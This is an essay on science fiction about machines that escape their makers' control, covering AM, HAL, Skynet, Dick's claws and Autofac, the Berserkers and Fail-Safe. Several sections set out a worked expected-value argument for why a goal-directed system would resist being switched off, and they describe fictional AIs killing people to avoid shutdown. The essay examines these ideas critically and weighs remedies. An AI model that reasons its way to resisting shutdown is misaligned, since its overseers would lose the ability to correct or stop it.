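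Ower also reads AM as a parody of the God of Exodus. AM appears as a burning bush and sends manna that tastes foul, and its name echoes God's reply to Moses, "I am that I am". Unlike God, who is complete in himself and happy alone, AM is alone and in torment. In Ower's view, people who try to play God can only reproduce their own faults, and AM came out of a world war.

HAL goes wrong for a different reason. It takes pride in telling the truth but has orders to hide the purpose of its mission from two of the astronauts, and the conflict makes it feel guilty. It tries to cut radio contact with Earth, kills one astronaut to conceal the attempt, and panics when the other threatens to disconnect it. Ower sees HAL as unable to feel for anyone else rather than cruel. HAL describes the man it has killed as an excellent crew member.

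Ower's reading makes AM's behaviour coherent, including the parts that serve no purpose, but it does so by giving AM a human psychology, down to Freudian stages of development. An electronic mind might be isolated from the world in just the way he describes and not be bothered by it. A reader who has a body can easily imagine envying sex and death, but it is not obvious that a machine without a body would miss them.

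Harris-Fain is less gloomy about the story. He suggests that AM may both love and hate its captives, since it sustains them, and that Ted is too paranoid to notice. He treats Ted's killing of his friends as heroic, because Ted accepts endless punishment to free them. Ellison himself called the story "positive, humanistic, upbeat". The heroic reading holds only if Ted is right that death was the only escape. Henningfeld objects that if Ted is unreliable, his part in the killings may simply be an act of paranoia.

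### The credit to Ellison in *The Terminator*

As Sarah Connor drives into the desert at the end of *The Terminator*, the screen shows the words "Acknowledgment to the works of Harlan Ellison". According to Electric Literature's *Was 1984's The Terminator a Harlan Ellison Rip-Off?*, the dispute behind the credit began when somebody told Ellison that the film's script resembled "Soldier", an episode he had written for the 1960s television series *The Outer Limits*. The credit names no particular work, which helps to explain why viewers who also know Ellison's story about AM often mistakenly assume that Cameron took Skynet from it.

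"Soldier" has two fighters who travel through time but, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *The Terminator Ripped Off One Of The Greatest Sci-Fi Writers*, no robots and no nuclear strike by an artificial intelligence. Some people also see a likeness between *The Terminator* and "Demon with a Glass Hand", the other script Ellison sold to the series, according to Den of Geek's *Did The Terminator Rip Off an Obscure 1960s TV Show?* Neither script is about AM.

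*A History of Plagiarism Claims Against James Cameron* finds no sign that Ellison ever filed a complaint, though many accounts say he sued. Ellison said the studio was eager to settle out of court and paid him around $65,000. He is the main source for these details, but the settlement and the resulting credit are well documented. Cameron may still have read the story about AM, but he would not have needed to, because the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* had already shown a defence computer that turns on its makers.

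### Skynet and the off switch

The two films explain Skynet differently. In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, says that people connected the new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. Without mentioning any provocation, he says the system "got smart", saw all people as a threat, not only those on the other side, and decided on extermination in a microsecond.

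In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, a reprogrammed Terminator, one of Skynet's humanlike machines, describes how the government hands over its nuclear forces to Skynet. Filmsite, a film reference site, quotes the line "human decisions are removed from strategic defense". Skynet learns very quickly and becomes self-aware in late August 1997. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. Three billion people die on 29 August, according to the film's opening narration, which Rhizome, a digital-art organisation, reproduces from the screenplay.

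Skynet's resistance could come from the same instrumental goal that Colossus had, staying in operation, and requires neither hatred nor even a fear of death. Suppose that a system chooses whichever action gives its goal the best chance, and that its picture of the world includes itself. It can work out that once it is off, it will do nothing more for the goal. If somebody tries to turn it off, staying on will then look better for nearly any goal, from defending a country to counting stars.

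The reasoning is easy to write down. Let *a* be the chance that the goal succeeds if the system keeps running, *b* the chance if people switch it off, and *q* the chance that resisting works. A system that complies gets *b*. A system that resists, and ends up switched off anyway if it fails, gets

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*)

This is larger than *b* whenever *a* is larger than *b* and resistance has any chance of success. With invented figures of 95 per cent for *a*, 80 per cent for *b* and 10 per cent for *q*, resisting gives 81.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for not resisting. The gain is tiny, but a system with no other goal will still resist.

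By the same sum, the system complies if it counts harm to its operators as a loss of more than 1.5 points on this scale. It also complies if it treats the operators' alarm as evidence that it is making a mistake, since *a* may then be lower than *b*. HAL's case suggests another remedy, which is to tell the system that disconnection is reversible. Ower notes that HAL's designers never did so. If HAL had known that it would wake up again, it would have had less to gain by killing the crew.

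This argument has a history outside fiction. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report to policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, traces it to Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation might be a basic drive of AI systems, and Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a highly intelligent system might develop it without anyone programming it in. Eden adds that Omohundro's argument relies on several assumptions, most importantly that the system weighs up the results of its actions and knows that people can switch it off. An ordinary computer does neither, so it doesn't resist being shut down. Developers have since begun to test AI models for self-preserving behaviour.

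After people first try to shut it down, Skynet has reason to expect more attempts, and any surviving group might make one. If their lives have no weight in its decisions, even a small risk justifies killing them all. Self-preservation and indifference are therefore enough to explain the extermination. Much of what Skynet does later fits the same pattern. Reese says that it kept some prisoners alive to load bodies in the disposal camps, so it spared people only while they were useful. It sends a Terminator back in time to kill Sarah Connor because her son will lead the people who defeat it. Reese warns that the Terminator feels no "pity, or remorse, or fear", and he does not mention hatred.

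If Skynet wanted to survive only so that it could defend the United States, that would explain why it resisted being switched off, but not why it provoked Russia into destroying the country. Either its programmers defined defence so badly that the definition left out the population, in which case Skynet belongs with Colossus, or it had come to want survival for its own sake. The films never make clear which, but the phrase "self-aware" suggests the second, and audiences have usually understood it that way.

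### Malice and indifference

The same reasoning does not explain AM. Its captives give it no information, weapons or protection. They take effort to keep alive and might conceivably do some damage. An AM that cared only about survival would have killed them with everyone else, and one that cared only about some project of its own would have ignored them. To torture them for a century, it has to value their pain. AM has no other humans left to practise for, so training does not explain the torture, even though Ted says the captives keep AM "proficient at hating man".

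Eden reports that nearly all careful writers on the dangers of AI reject the idea that machines will spontaneously turn hostile. They consider it anthropomorphic because it assumes that a human trait will simply appear in something that is not human, and they worry instead about machines' indifference.

There is good reason to expect indifference, because hatred is a very specific goal and most goals a machine might have do not involve people. A machine with one of those goals may still kill people who get in its way or whose resources it can use, but it has no reason to prolong their suffering. Human hatred probably goes back to living in groups, where a reputation for revenge could protect a person from being wronged again, but AM is alone on a dead planet and has no reputation to protect.

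Eden uses *The Terminator* as his example of the malevolent machine, citing the robots that chase crowds and gun them down, but AM would have been a better example. In the plot, Skynet does roughly what Eden's own sources predict of a powerful system whose only goal is to stay on. The film looks like a story about malice because Cameron gave the machines metal skulls and red eyes.

A defender of Ellison can answer that people built AM to fight a war, so it is not a random pick from all possible machines. Most computers give enemy casualties no value either way, but a war computer may count them as success. If "the enemy" comes to include everyone, as it does for Skynet in Reese's account and perhaps for AM when the three networks link, the machine already has a goal that is hostile to all people. That hostility would have come from its makers, who had aimed it at somebody else.

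This answer explains the killing better than the torture. A machine whose goal is to win gains nothing by torturing an enemy instead of killing it. A machine that scored points for each injury instead of for victory, however, would have a reason to keep its last few enemies alive and go on hurting them. That would make AM another case of literal obedience, and it fits Ted's complaint that the captives are all AM has to do with its endless time. But the story doesn't mention AM's makers scoring it this way, and Ted's own explanation is resentment.

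Ellison's defence was that machines take after the people who program them. "Garbage in, garbage out", he said of his screenplay for Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, adding that people with madness in them will program madness into their machines. Harris-Fain, who quotes this, also found a supercomputer similar to AM in a novel Ellison published in 1960. That computer stays benevolent because it follows Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. So Ellison did not think that intelligence makes a machine hateful. The editors of a later collection of his work asked whether machines that store human knowledge might also store hatred and paranoia, and succumb to them.

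Eden's objection is weaker against this version. If a machine learned hatred from people, the hatred has a source, and calling it anthropomorphic is no rebuttal. But a machine that learns hatred from people could learn other things from them too. In *Star Trek*, M-5 took on Daystrom's conscience along with his fear, and the conscience stopped it. AM shows no pity in 109 years. A defender of Ellison has to assume either that AM learned only from the war or that its captivity drove out everything else. Both are possible, and the story's "killing data" gives the first some support, but either would make AM a rarer kind of machine than Skynet.

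## Weapons that keep fighting after the war: Second Variety and the Berserkers

In a group of stories from the 1950s and 1960s, weapons escape their makers' control simply by carrying on with their job after the war. They are not driven by hatred of people, as AM is, or by a wish to survive, as Skynet is.

The argument behind these stories starts with a reasonable military requirement that weapons keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters. Otherwise, an enemy could easily defeat them by bombing headquarters or jamming the radio. But a weapon also stops receiving orders when the war is over and the people who sent them are dead or have gone home. Unless it has another way to find out that the war has ended, it cannot tell these situations apart and keeps fighting. A land mine is the simplest example, since it can kill a farmer decades after the soldiers who buried it have left.

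A weapon that can move, repair itself and make copies of itself is much harder to outlast than a mine, which stays where it is and cannot replace itself. The machines in "Second Variety" and the Berserker stories have some or all of these abilities.

### Bombers without bombs

The machines in Miller's *Dumb Waiter* (1952) only keep running. Brians calls it the earliest story about battle machines that fight on after their masters have disappeared. That may be true of the nuclear-war fiction he surveyed, but the *Berserkers* entry in the online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (SFE) lists an older case. In Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), a ship left over from an ancient interstellar war is programmed to wipe out organic life.

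Miller's story opens three years after a war that machines fought for people. A radioactive dust attack has emptied a city, but a computer called Central still runs it. Worlds Without End's *Reviewing Miller, Part 3* describes robot policemen who arrest anyone who breaks the old traffic laws and put them in crumbling jails, where prisoners are served empty trays until they starve. Rusting bombers still fly missions every day, although they have no bombs left.

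This baffles the survivors. *A Study of Human Technological Progress and Regress* (Hussein and Atiyah, 2019) recounts a roadside conversation in which a man complains that the bombers ought to know by now that they are empty, because these machines are supposed to be able to learn. The likely explanation is that Central learns to do its job better, and the job doesn't require it to find out whether the war is still on. It could become very good at sending out bombers on time without ever checking what they achieve.

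Most of the survivors want to blow Central up. The hero, an engineer named Mitch Laskell, wants to enter the city and rewrite Central's instructions, because he fears that people who destroy this civilisation's machines may never build another civilisation. He blames the users, who pressed buttons for years without learning how anything worked. Hussein and Atiyah agree with him and treat the story as a plea for technical education. Their reading is partly right, but the people who designed Central were educated, and they failed to provide for the end of the war.

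### How the claws changed

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) added factories that design their own weapons. The Soviet Union has destroyed most of North America, and the American bloc's governments have moved to a base on the Moon. Their remaining troops are close to defeat when old underground factories behind the Soviet lines start making "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that home in on the warmth of living bodies. Within about a year the claws have practically won the war. A Soviet messenger then asks for talks, and an American officer, Major Hendricks, sets out across the ash to find out why.

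The claws change in stages, starting with new variations. Technicians on the Moon design the early ones, some with feelers and others able to fly or jump. The factories are too dangerous to approach, so people leave them to run themselves. The claws learn to repair themselves, and Hendricks keeps noticing types he has never seen. The surviving Soviet soldiers, whose side discovered the reason only a week earlier, tell him that the factories have begun to invent new models without the technicians.

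The designs are then selected by how well they kill. Soldiers could shoot a metal sphere as soon as they saw it, so the spheres seldom got inside a bunker. Variety One looks like a wounded soldier on a crutch who begs for shelter, and it broke the whole northern end of the Soviet line before anyone understood what it was. Variety Three, which works even better, looks like a small boy named David carrying a teddy bear. Once the soldiers take in one David, he lets in hundreds more.

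Dick does not explain how the factories find out which models succeed. One claw comes back from a Soviet bunker carrying human remains, so information could presumably return the same way. A factory with that information could favour the successful models without understanding anything about soldiers or children. Suppose spheres get into a bunker on 1 per cent of attempts and Davids on 10 per cent, and a factory divides each production run between the two in proportion to how many of each got in on the last run. If it starts with one David for every 999 spheres, the ratio of Davids to spheres grows tenfold with every run. Davids make up half of production after three runs and 99 per cent after five. A model only a tenth better than the spheres, starting from the same share, would overtake them after 73 runs.

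The factories might instead have predicted that soldiers would pity a lost child and designed a robot to look like one. The story fits both design and selection, but selection makes the stronger case for the danger because it requires so little intelligence.

The loss of the distinction between friend and enemy is the most interesting stage, because the claws never made that distinction themselves. Hendricks's side, the UN forces, relies on wrist tabs whose hard radiation disables any claw that comes close. A man who loses his tab becomes a target whatever his uniform. The new varieties are lined with lead, so the tabs do not affect them.

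The reason selection would favour lead is not obvious. Russians have no tabs, so the lining would not help a claw kill them. It would help only if the factories also counted dead Americans as successes, as they would if they had always counted every death. Alternatively, the lead may protect delicate circuits from battlefield radiation and stop the tabs from working by accident. Neither explanation requires a machine to decide to change sides.

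Finally the varieties turn on one another. Each comes from a different factory, and they seem to communicate very little. Hendricks joins two soldiers, Rudi and Klaus, and a young woman, Tasso. Klaus kills Rudi, claiming that he is a machine, but the body is human. Tasso later shoots Klaus, who flies apart into gears. She persuades Hendricks to give her his one-seat rocket and the signal for the Moon Base. He then sees several more Tassos walking towards him, which reveals that she was the Second Variety. In his last moments he remembers the powerful bomb she had used against the Davids and realises that a factory must have designed it to destroy the other varieties.

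The original order does not explain that bomb, since the other claws are not alive. Dick does not say whether the factories competed for the same metal or the same victims, but if they did, the bomb would make sense, because a factory that destroyed its rivals would have more for its own models.

The argument about mindless persistence also doesn't account for how much the machines in "Second Variety" plan. Tasso keeps up a false identity for days and promises rescue in exchange for a map, which takes about as much planning as a human spy would need. But her purpose is still the one her makers chose. "They're doing what they were designed to do," Rudi tells Hendricks, and Tasso later tells him much the same.

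### A shutdown rule that nothing can trigger

Dick returned to self-running factories in "Autofac", published in the November 1955 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* (The World Dick Made, *Autofac*; full text: Fandom, *Autofac*). These factories make food, clothes and razor blades, not weapons. An Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up the network at the start of a global war to keep the population supplied. The war is now over, the Institute is gone, and nobody remembers how to give the factories an order. The network has used up half a dozen basic minerals.

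A group of survivors tries to contact the network. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They then spit out the milk and report on the complaints form that it is "pizzled", a word they have made up. The factory cannot interpret the word, so it sends a talking machine to investigate. The survivors' leader, O'Neill, tells the machine that people want to run their own industry. It replies that the network will shut down only when its output "merely duplicates outside production", but there is no outside production to duplicate.

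This is a real stop condition, and it probably looked sensible when the Institute wrote it, since it keeps the factories open while people still depend on them. But people cannot produce anything without machinery and raw materials, and the network holds both, so it prevents the condition from being met.

The survivors also discuss whether anyone limited the factories' growth. Each factory must stay within its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. Force does not help either. When the crowd beats the talking machine to pieces, a repair team collects the parts and an identical machine walks in. O'Neill had once short-circuited a factory's fence, and the factory built a better one.

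He succeeds only by exploiting a shortage. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both low on tungsten, so his group piles up every scrap they can find at a point equally far from each. The two factories' collecting machines fight over it, and within days the whole network is at war and has stopped all deliveries. Dick gives these factories a motive that is missing from "Second Variety", since they fight without emotion over a material both need.

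More than a year later, the settlements are growing their own wheat and weaving coarse cloth. This is loosely outside production and might eventually have met the shutdown condition, but the factories now make weapons instead of consumer goods. The last projectile wrecks the Kansas City factory. Beneath the ruins, a sealed level still works and fires small capsules into the sky in every direction. One has split open on the ground, and inside it machines smaller than ants are building a miniature copy of the factory.

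### The Berserkers, the Bolos and Lem's swarm

Fred Saberhagen wrote about much larger machines that range across the galaxy. His first Berserker story, *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), was originally published as "Fortress Ship" in January 1963. It describes a vast fortress with nothing alive on board, which wages an "unconscious war against life" and can reduce a planet's surface to dust and steam in two days. Its long-dead masters built it as a random factor, so that no enemy could predict its tactics.

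EBSCO, a library database company, summarises the machines' fictional history. The Builders and the Red Race fought each other for centuries before the Builders made a self-replicating weapon programmed to destroy any life it met. It wiped out the Red Race and, according to the cover text of Saberhagen's *The berserker wars* (1981), its creators too. Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen’s Berserker* (2017), a review on a science blog, attributes both extinctions to machines that followed their programming exactly.

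That makes the Berserkers a case of literal obedience as well as persistence. The Builders wanted the Red Race dead but instructed the machines to destroy "life", which included the Builders themselves. If the weapons had worn out after a century, the mistake would have ended with the two peoples who fought the war. Instead, the machines repaired and copied themselves and eventually reached humans, who had nothing to do with it.

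The Berserkers can negotiate, plan and deceive without ever reconsidering their goal, so greater intelligence makes them more dangerous but gives them no reason to stop. In a sample from the publisher Baen, a scientist asks a damaged Berserker for its old astronomical records, and it asks what lives he will offer it to destroy in return. In "Goodlife", also from 1963, human collaborators serve the machines to stay alive a little longer.

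Keith Laumer's Bolos are enormous intelligent tanks, and Brians describes some of them as battle machines reactivated by accident. In "The Last Command" (1967), blasting at a building site wakes a Bolo that has been underground for decades. It takes the explosions for an enemy attack and heads for the city. An old man who once commanded it stops it by walking out and ordering it to halt, but its radiation will kill him.

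In *The Invincible* (1964), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a spaceship's crew meets clouds of tiny metal insects that erase the memories of people and computers. The ship's biologist suggests that the insects descend from the robots of an alien ship whose crew died out millions of years ago. In his account, small, simple robots that could act as a swarm beat the larger and cleverer ones. Selection in "Second Variety" produces machines clever enough to pass for human, but in Lem's novel it removes intelligence because intelligence did not help the robots survive.

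### What the makers left out

Laumer's story is the only one in which the makers left a safeguard that works. The Bolo still recognises a commander's authority, and one commander happens to be alive. If he had died a year earlier, the tank would have reached the city. Central in "Dumb Waiter" is similar, since it cannot register that the war has ended, but somebody with enough skill might still correct it.

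In "Second Variety" the people with authority are alive too. When Hendricks's bunker calls the Moon, a general approves the mission. But Dick shows no way to give the factories orders, and nobody tries to. The network in "Autofac" has a stop condition that can never be met and no limit on its total size. The Berserkers and Lem's swarm have no stop condition, no limit on copying and no living masters.

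A limit on copying looks like the best of these safeguards, because it does not depend on anyone surviving or on a machine recognising peace. Machines that cannot multiply eventually wear out. But where factories alter their own designs, selection can undo any rule, including this one. If a factory occasionally left out the instruction to stop after a thousand copies, the lines without it would keep growing after the others had died out. To prevent this, the makers would have to ensure that factories copy the rule exactly every time, or withhold something the factories need, such as a part that only people can make.

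### Energy, materials and repair

Energy is probably the smallest problem for machines like these. Dick's claw factories once made atomic projectiles, so they may well have nuclear fuel. The claws themselves would need a compact power source, which Dick never describes, and sunlight would be little use to them under permanent ash clouds. The Berserkers travel among the stars, where energy is plentiful.

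Repair is harder than Miller makes it look. Imagine a bomber with 1,000 essential parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day's flight. The chance that it flies every day for a month without a failure is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

Over three years the chance is practically zero. Central must therefore have working hangars, fuel and spare parts, and somebody or something has to make the parts. Rust on the bombers suggests that the supply of parts is failing.

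Machines that copy themselves can persist even though each one eventually breaks down, as long as each produces, on average, more than one working successor first. If a factory in "Autofac" fires 2,000 capsules and one in 1,000 grows into a new factory, the number of factories doubles with each generation and passes a billion after thirty. If only one in 3,000 succeeds, each factory produces an average of two-thirds of a successor, and the factories eventually die out.

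Materials would probably decide which of these happens. Tungsten makes up roughly one part per million of the Earth's crust, so a capsule that landed on ordinary rock would have to process about a thousand tonnes of it to get a kilogram. Ruins and wrecked machines are a much richer source, and Dick's last ore cart is scavenging from them. But the old network ran short even with mines and fleets of trucks, and machines smaller than ants, scattered at random, seem unlikely to do better. Dick's account of the factories' war supports this doubt. As supplies run out, New York loses control of its vehicles, and San Francisco, which once sent hundreds of projectiles, sends one in a month.

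The plot therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the machines can make every one of their own parts from raw materials without people. "Second Variety", "Autofac", the Berserker stories and *The Invincible* all assume this. A factory that makes only 99 per cent of its parts will stop when its stock of the others runs out. Dick also assumes that nobody destroys the factories, though the governments in "Second Variety" still fire projectiles from the Moon every day and could presumably aim some at them.

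Self-sufficient manufacture affects how long the danger lasts more than how severe it is at first. The claws overran both armies in about a year, and a large enough stockpile of parts could have kept their factories running that long. If they had depended on such a stockpile, the claws might still have killed nearly everyone on Earth, but they would not have become the new species that Hendricks imagines.

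## Catastrophe without a thinking machine: Fail-Safe, Dr. Strangelove and WarGames

The claws and the Berserkers could hunt, plan and deceive. Other writers of the same years thought that a radar, a radio and a rule for what to do when a signal arrives could be enough for a war to escape control, even if no machine had a goal of its own. In their stories, people decide in advance how to answer an attack, hand the response to a system that works faster than they can think, and leave themselves no reliable way to call it back.

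### Level 7 and the automatic reply

Mordecai Roshwald's novel *Level 7* (1959) is the diary of X-127, an officer who lives in a sealed shelter 4,000 feet underground and whose job is to push buttons. A fault in the enemy's guidance systems sends twelve nuclear rockets towards his country, and an anonymous voice orders him to retaliate (Dietz, *Level 7 by Mordecai Roshwald*, 2019). His country replies with two thousand rockets, which end the war in less than three hours (Kirkus Reviews, 1960). The people in the shelters later learn that the orders came from automatic systems responding to the first accident, not from a commander who had weighed the evidence.

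Requiring X-127 or a fellow officer to push the button is a weak safeguard, because the shelter's planners chose people who were unlikely to refuse. A review by Cadre quotes the rule that recruits must have "no strong personal attachment to anybody remaining on earth". Officer X-117 pushes the first three buttons but refuses the fourth, which releases the weapons meant to spread radiation. By then three waves of missiles have been launched. Radiation kills everyone in the shallower shelters, and a leak from Level 7's own reactor kills the last 500 people, whose shelter could have supported them and their descendants for 500 years.

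John Brunner's *The Brink*, which came out in Britain the same year, starts with a similar accident. In Brians's summary, a Russian rocket crashes near an American missile site and bombers set off to retaliate, but an officer realises that the rocket was a stray spacecraft and recalls them. His superiors suspect him of being a Communist. Unlike X-127, he has time to examine the evidence and can call his weapons back.

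### How the bombers in Fail-Safe reach Moscow

The political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler also wrote about bombers that can turn back, so they had to explain in *Fail-Safe* why one group does not. The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised the book during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and TCM's *The Big Idea* puts its sales at more than two million.

American radar picks up an unidentified aircraft coming from Europe and then loses it. The Air Force begins a routine alert and sends bombers to their fail-safe points, where they must wait for an attack code before going further. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner that has strayed off course, and headquarters in Omaha recalls the bombers. But nobody notices that, at the height of the alert, a component in one of the machines there failed and the machine sent the attack code to the six planes of Group Six.

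The group's commander, Colonel Grady, follows his instructions. The code matches the secret papers on board. He radios Omaha to check, but Soviet jamming blocks the reply. A crew would expect a valid code and a jammed radio at the start of a real war, so Grady concludes that one has begun and heads for Moscow.

The President orders fighters to chase the bombers, but the fighters run out of fuel and fall into the Arctic Ocean. He telephones the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, and offers to help shoot the bombers down. When three planes are left, an American general tells the Soviet air defence commander to ignore one of them because it carries only decoys and jamming equipment. The commander suspects a trick and sends his aircraft after all three, which lets the two real bombers through.

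The President finally reaches Grady by radio, but Grady ignores him because the Air Force has trained its crews to treat a late recall as a Soviet trick. The training is sensible, because without it anyone who could imitate the President's voice could stop an American attack. One plane survives and destroys Moscow. To prove that the attack was an accident and prevent a wider war, the President orders an American bomber to destroy New York.

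Brians finds this bargain the least persuasive part of the novel. He is more convinced by how cold-war hostility drives both sides once the alert is high. The Soviet commander's mistrust, which no machine causes, supports this view because it ruins the best chance of stopping the bombers.

### Hook's rebuttal and what survives it

Burdick and Wheeler claimed to be describing a real danger. They wrote in their introduction that accidental war was becoming more probable as defence systems grew more complex, and that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur".

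The Pentagon responded to *Fail-Safe* two days before the novel's publication. Realtime1960s' *Pentagon Denies Possibility of Accidental War* (1962) reproduces a news report in which officials said that bombers on alert turned back unless they received a specific order to go on, so a breakdown would prevent a bombing. Time's *Fact & Fiction* added that Omaha had no machines like those in the novel and that the bombers carried no box to receive their signals. Each pilot needed a spoken order that only the President could authorize and that several levels of command had to authenticate.

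Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, made the same case in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963), which he had expanded from a magazine review. He also thought the novel did harm, because it exaggerated the risks of defending the free world until they seemed far greater than the danger from its enemies. The drama critic Robert Brustein mocked him for refuting a shoddy fantasy in such detail. Kenneth Stern, from Hook's department, replied that Hook was correcting a false belief about a precaution that already existed, and Brustein called this a rationalistic approach to an irrational problem (Stern and Brustein, 1964). Hook (1964) pointed out that the novel had claimed to be true. That seems a good answer, since it is fair to check the claims of a novel that appeals to experts and probability.

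Hook and the Pentagon make the stronger case about the equipment, because a faulty component could release a code stored in a machine much more easily than it could imitate an officer speaking an authenticated order. But the complaint that the novel reverses the fail-safe principle is exaggerated. Burdick and Wheeler's bombers also go home if they receive no code, and their system fails by sending an order that nobody gave. The novel does depart from the principle when Grady treats his failure to reach Omaha as a reason to go on.

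The appeal to the laws of probability does not prove that accidental war is inescapable. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small, the chance of war approaches certainty over enough years, but if the risk keeps falling, it may not. A risk that begins at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade gives a total chance of only about 14 per cent over all future time. Accidental war is inescapable only if people stop reducing the risk, or if growing complexity offsets their efforts.

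The novel is stronger on how failures combine. Suppose that an alert ends in disaster only if a false order goes out, the crew cannot check it and the recall fails, and that each of these happens in 1 alert out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in a million alerts, but in a crisis they are probably related. If false orders are just as rare, but an alarmed enemy jams the radio half the time and crews who have lost contact disbelieve a recall half the time, 1 alert in 400 ends in disaster, a risk that engineers would miss if they tested each part separately.

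The evidence available at the time could not settle the matter. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* describes one school that trusted the military's safeguards and another that pointed to 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. That record does not show that the risk was small, because even if one failure in 17 led to a detonation, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 50 without one. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, likewise contrasts the official story of firm presidential control with the risks of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use that both superpowers ran.

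Hook's rebuttal also applies best to bombers. A missile cannot be recalled even when every radio works, and the bargaining that saves most of the world in *Fail-Safe* happens while the planes are still in the air.

### Accidents and decisions

The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, so he wanted governments to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. He found it hard to imagine a false alarm leading to full-scale war unless each side believed it had to strike quickly. A leader who loses nothing by delaying an hour can wait for better evidence.

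His point can be put as a sum. Let *A* be what a country loses in a war it starts, *B* what it loses if the enemy strikes first, and *q* the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Starting the war costs *A*, and waiting costs *qB* on average, so starting it looks better when

*q* > *A*/*B*

If striking first would cut the loss from 100 to 20, a leader has to be only 20 per cent sure that an attack is coming before a first strike makes sense. If the enemy's missiles are so well protected that striking first would cut the loss only to 95, the leader has to be 95 per cent sure. Protecting missiles therefore makes false alarms less dangerous, though it doesn't make them less frequent.

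*Level 7* is a difficult case for Schelling because nobody decides anything after the accident. He could reply that the decision that needed constraining came earlier, when the country adopted an automatic response. That is probably the best way to read the novel. A government that delegates retaliation to a machine decides before it has any evidence about the particular attack.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

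Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took such a decision to its extreme by imagining a doomsday machine, which would destroy the world automatically under a set condition and which nobody could switch off. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, supposes that $10 billion would buy one. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet down and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country, the machine would kill everybody on Earth.

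Kahn was interested in why this would make a good threat. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, firing back will not save them, so the country's leader might decide not to. A huge threat can also be hard to believe. *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (Wang, 2014) quotes an essay that compares a parent who threatens to kill a child for scratching the car with one who threatens to ground the child for a week.

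An attacker who expects to gain *G*, and to lose *L* if the other side retaliates with probability *r*, has reason to hold back when

*rL* > *G*

Bigger bombs increase *L*, but they may reduce *r* if the attacker doubts that anyone would use them. The doomsday machine maximizes *L* and, if it works, sets *r* to 1, because nobody can have second thoughts.

The same feature makes an error fatal. Suppose that ordinary deterrence leaves a 1 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills a fifth of humanity, an expected loss of 0.2 per cent of humanity a year. If the machine cuts the yearly chance of an attack to 0.1 per cent, but any attack kills everyone, the expected loss falls to 0.1 per cent. But if the machine also goes off by mistake once in a thousand years, that adds another 0.1 per cent and the advantage disappears. Its builders could never run a full test to find out how reliable it was.

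Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found. The machine does well on the first four and badly on the last two. Kahn called it nearly ideal for deterring a direct attack, "barring such things as coding errors", but rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and nobody would have a chance to intervene.

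Kahn also considered a computer that would follow world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviets broke any rule on a published list. He wrote that the Soviets would rush to build their own, and that the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side to have such a machine. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up an official requirement for a doomsday machine, but found that everyone rejected the idea. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliation.

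Kahn worried less about the Doomsday Machine than about a "Homicide Pact", in which a side that attacks is automatically destroyed by the other. He thought the pact was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. He used the Doomsday Machine to criticise strategists who planned for a single, uncontrollable exchange, though readers often take him for an advocate of it.

### The secret device in Dr. Strangelove

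According to the essay Wang quotes, Stanley Kubrick made his producer read Kahn's book, met Kahn several times and took the term "Doomsday Machine" from him. But the idea was already in the novel Kubrick adapted, Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958). George's general thinks war with Russia is inevitable and America can win only by starting it, so he sends his bombers and leaves his government to follow. He does not know that the Soviets have secretly built a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks them. In the novel, luck prevents the disaster. Schelling considered the book more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start.

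*Dr. Strangelove* (1964) turns the plot into a comedy and lets the disaster happen. General Jack D. Ripper, who believes that Communists are polluting Americans' "precious bodily fluids" through fluoridated water, sends his B-52s to attack under Plan R. The plan is meant to make retaliation more certain by allowing a junior commander to order it if an enemy has killed his superiors. To guard against fake orders, the crews set their radios to reject any message without a three-letter code. Trying all 17,576 codes would take two days, at about ten seconds each.

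A British officer works out the code from Ripper's doodles, and all the bombers turn back except one, because a Soviet missile has wrecked its radio. Its crew fly below the radar, switch targets and repair the jammed bomb doors in time. Their skill lets them complete the attack, which sets off the Soviet machine, a collection of buried cobalt bombs whose fallout will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years. The machine also explodes if anyone tries to disarm it. This makes the threat more certain, as does Colossus's lack of an off switch.

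Dr. Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, points out that such a machine deters only people who know about it. The Soviet ambassador explains that the Premier had planned to announce it at the Party Congress the following week.

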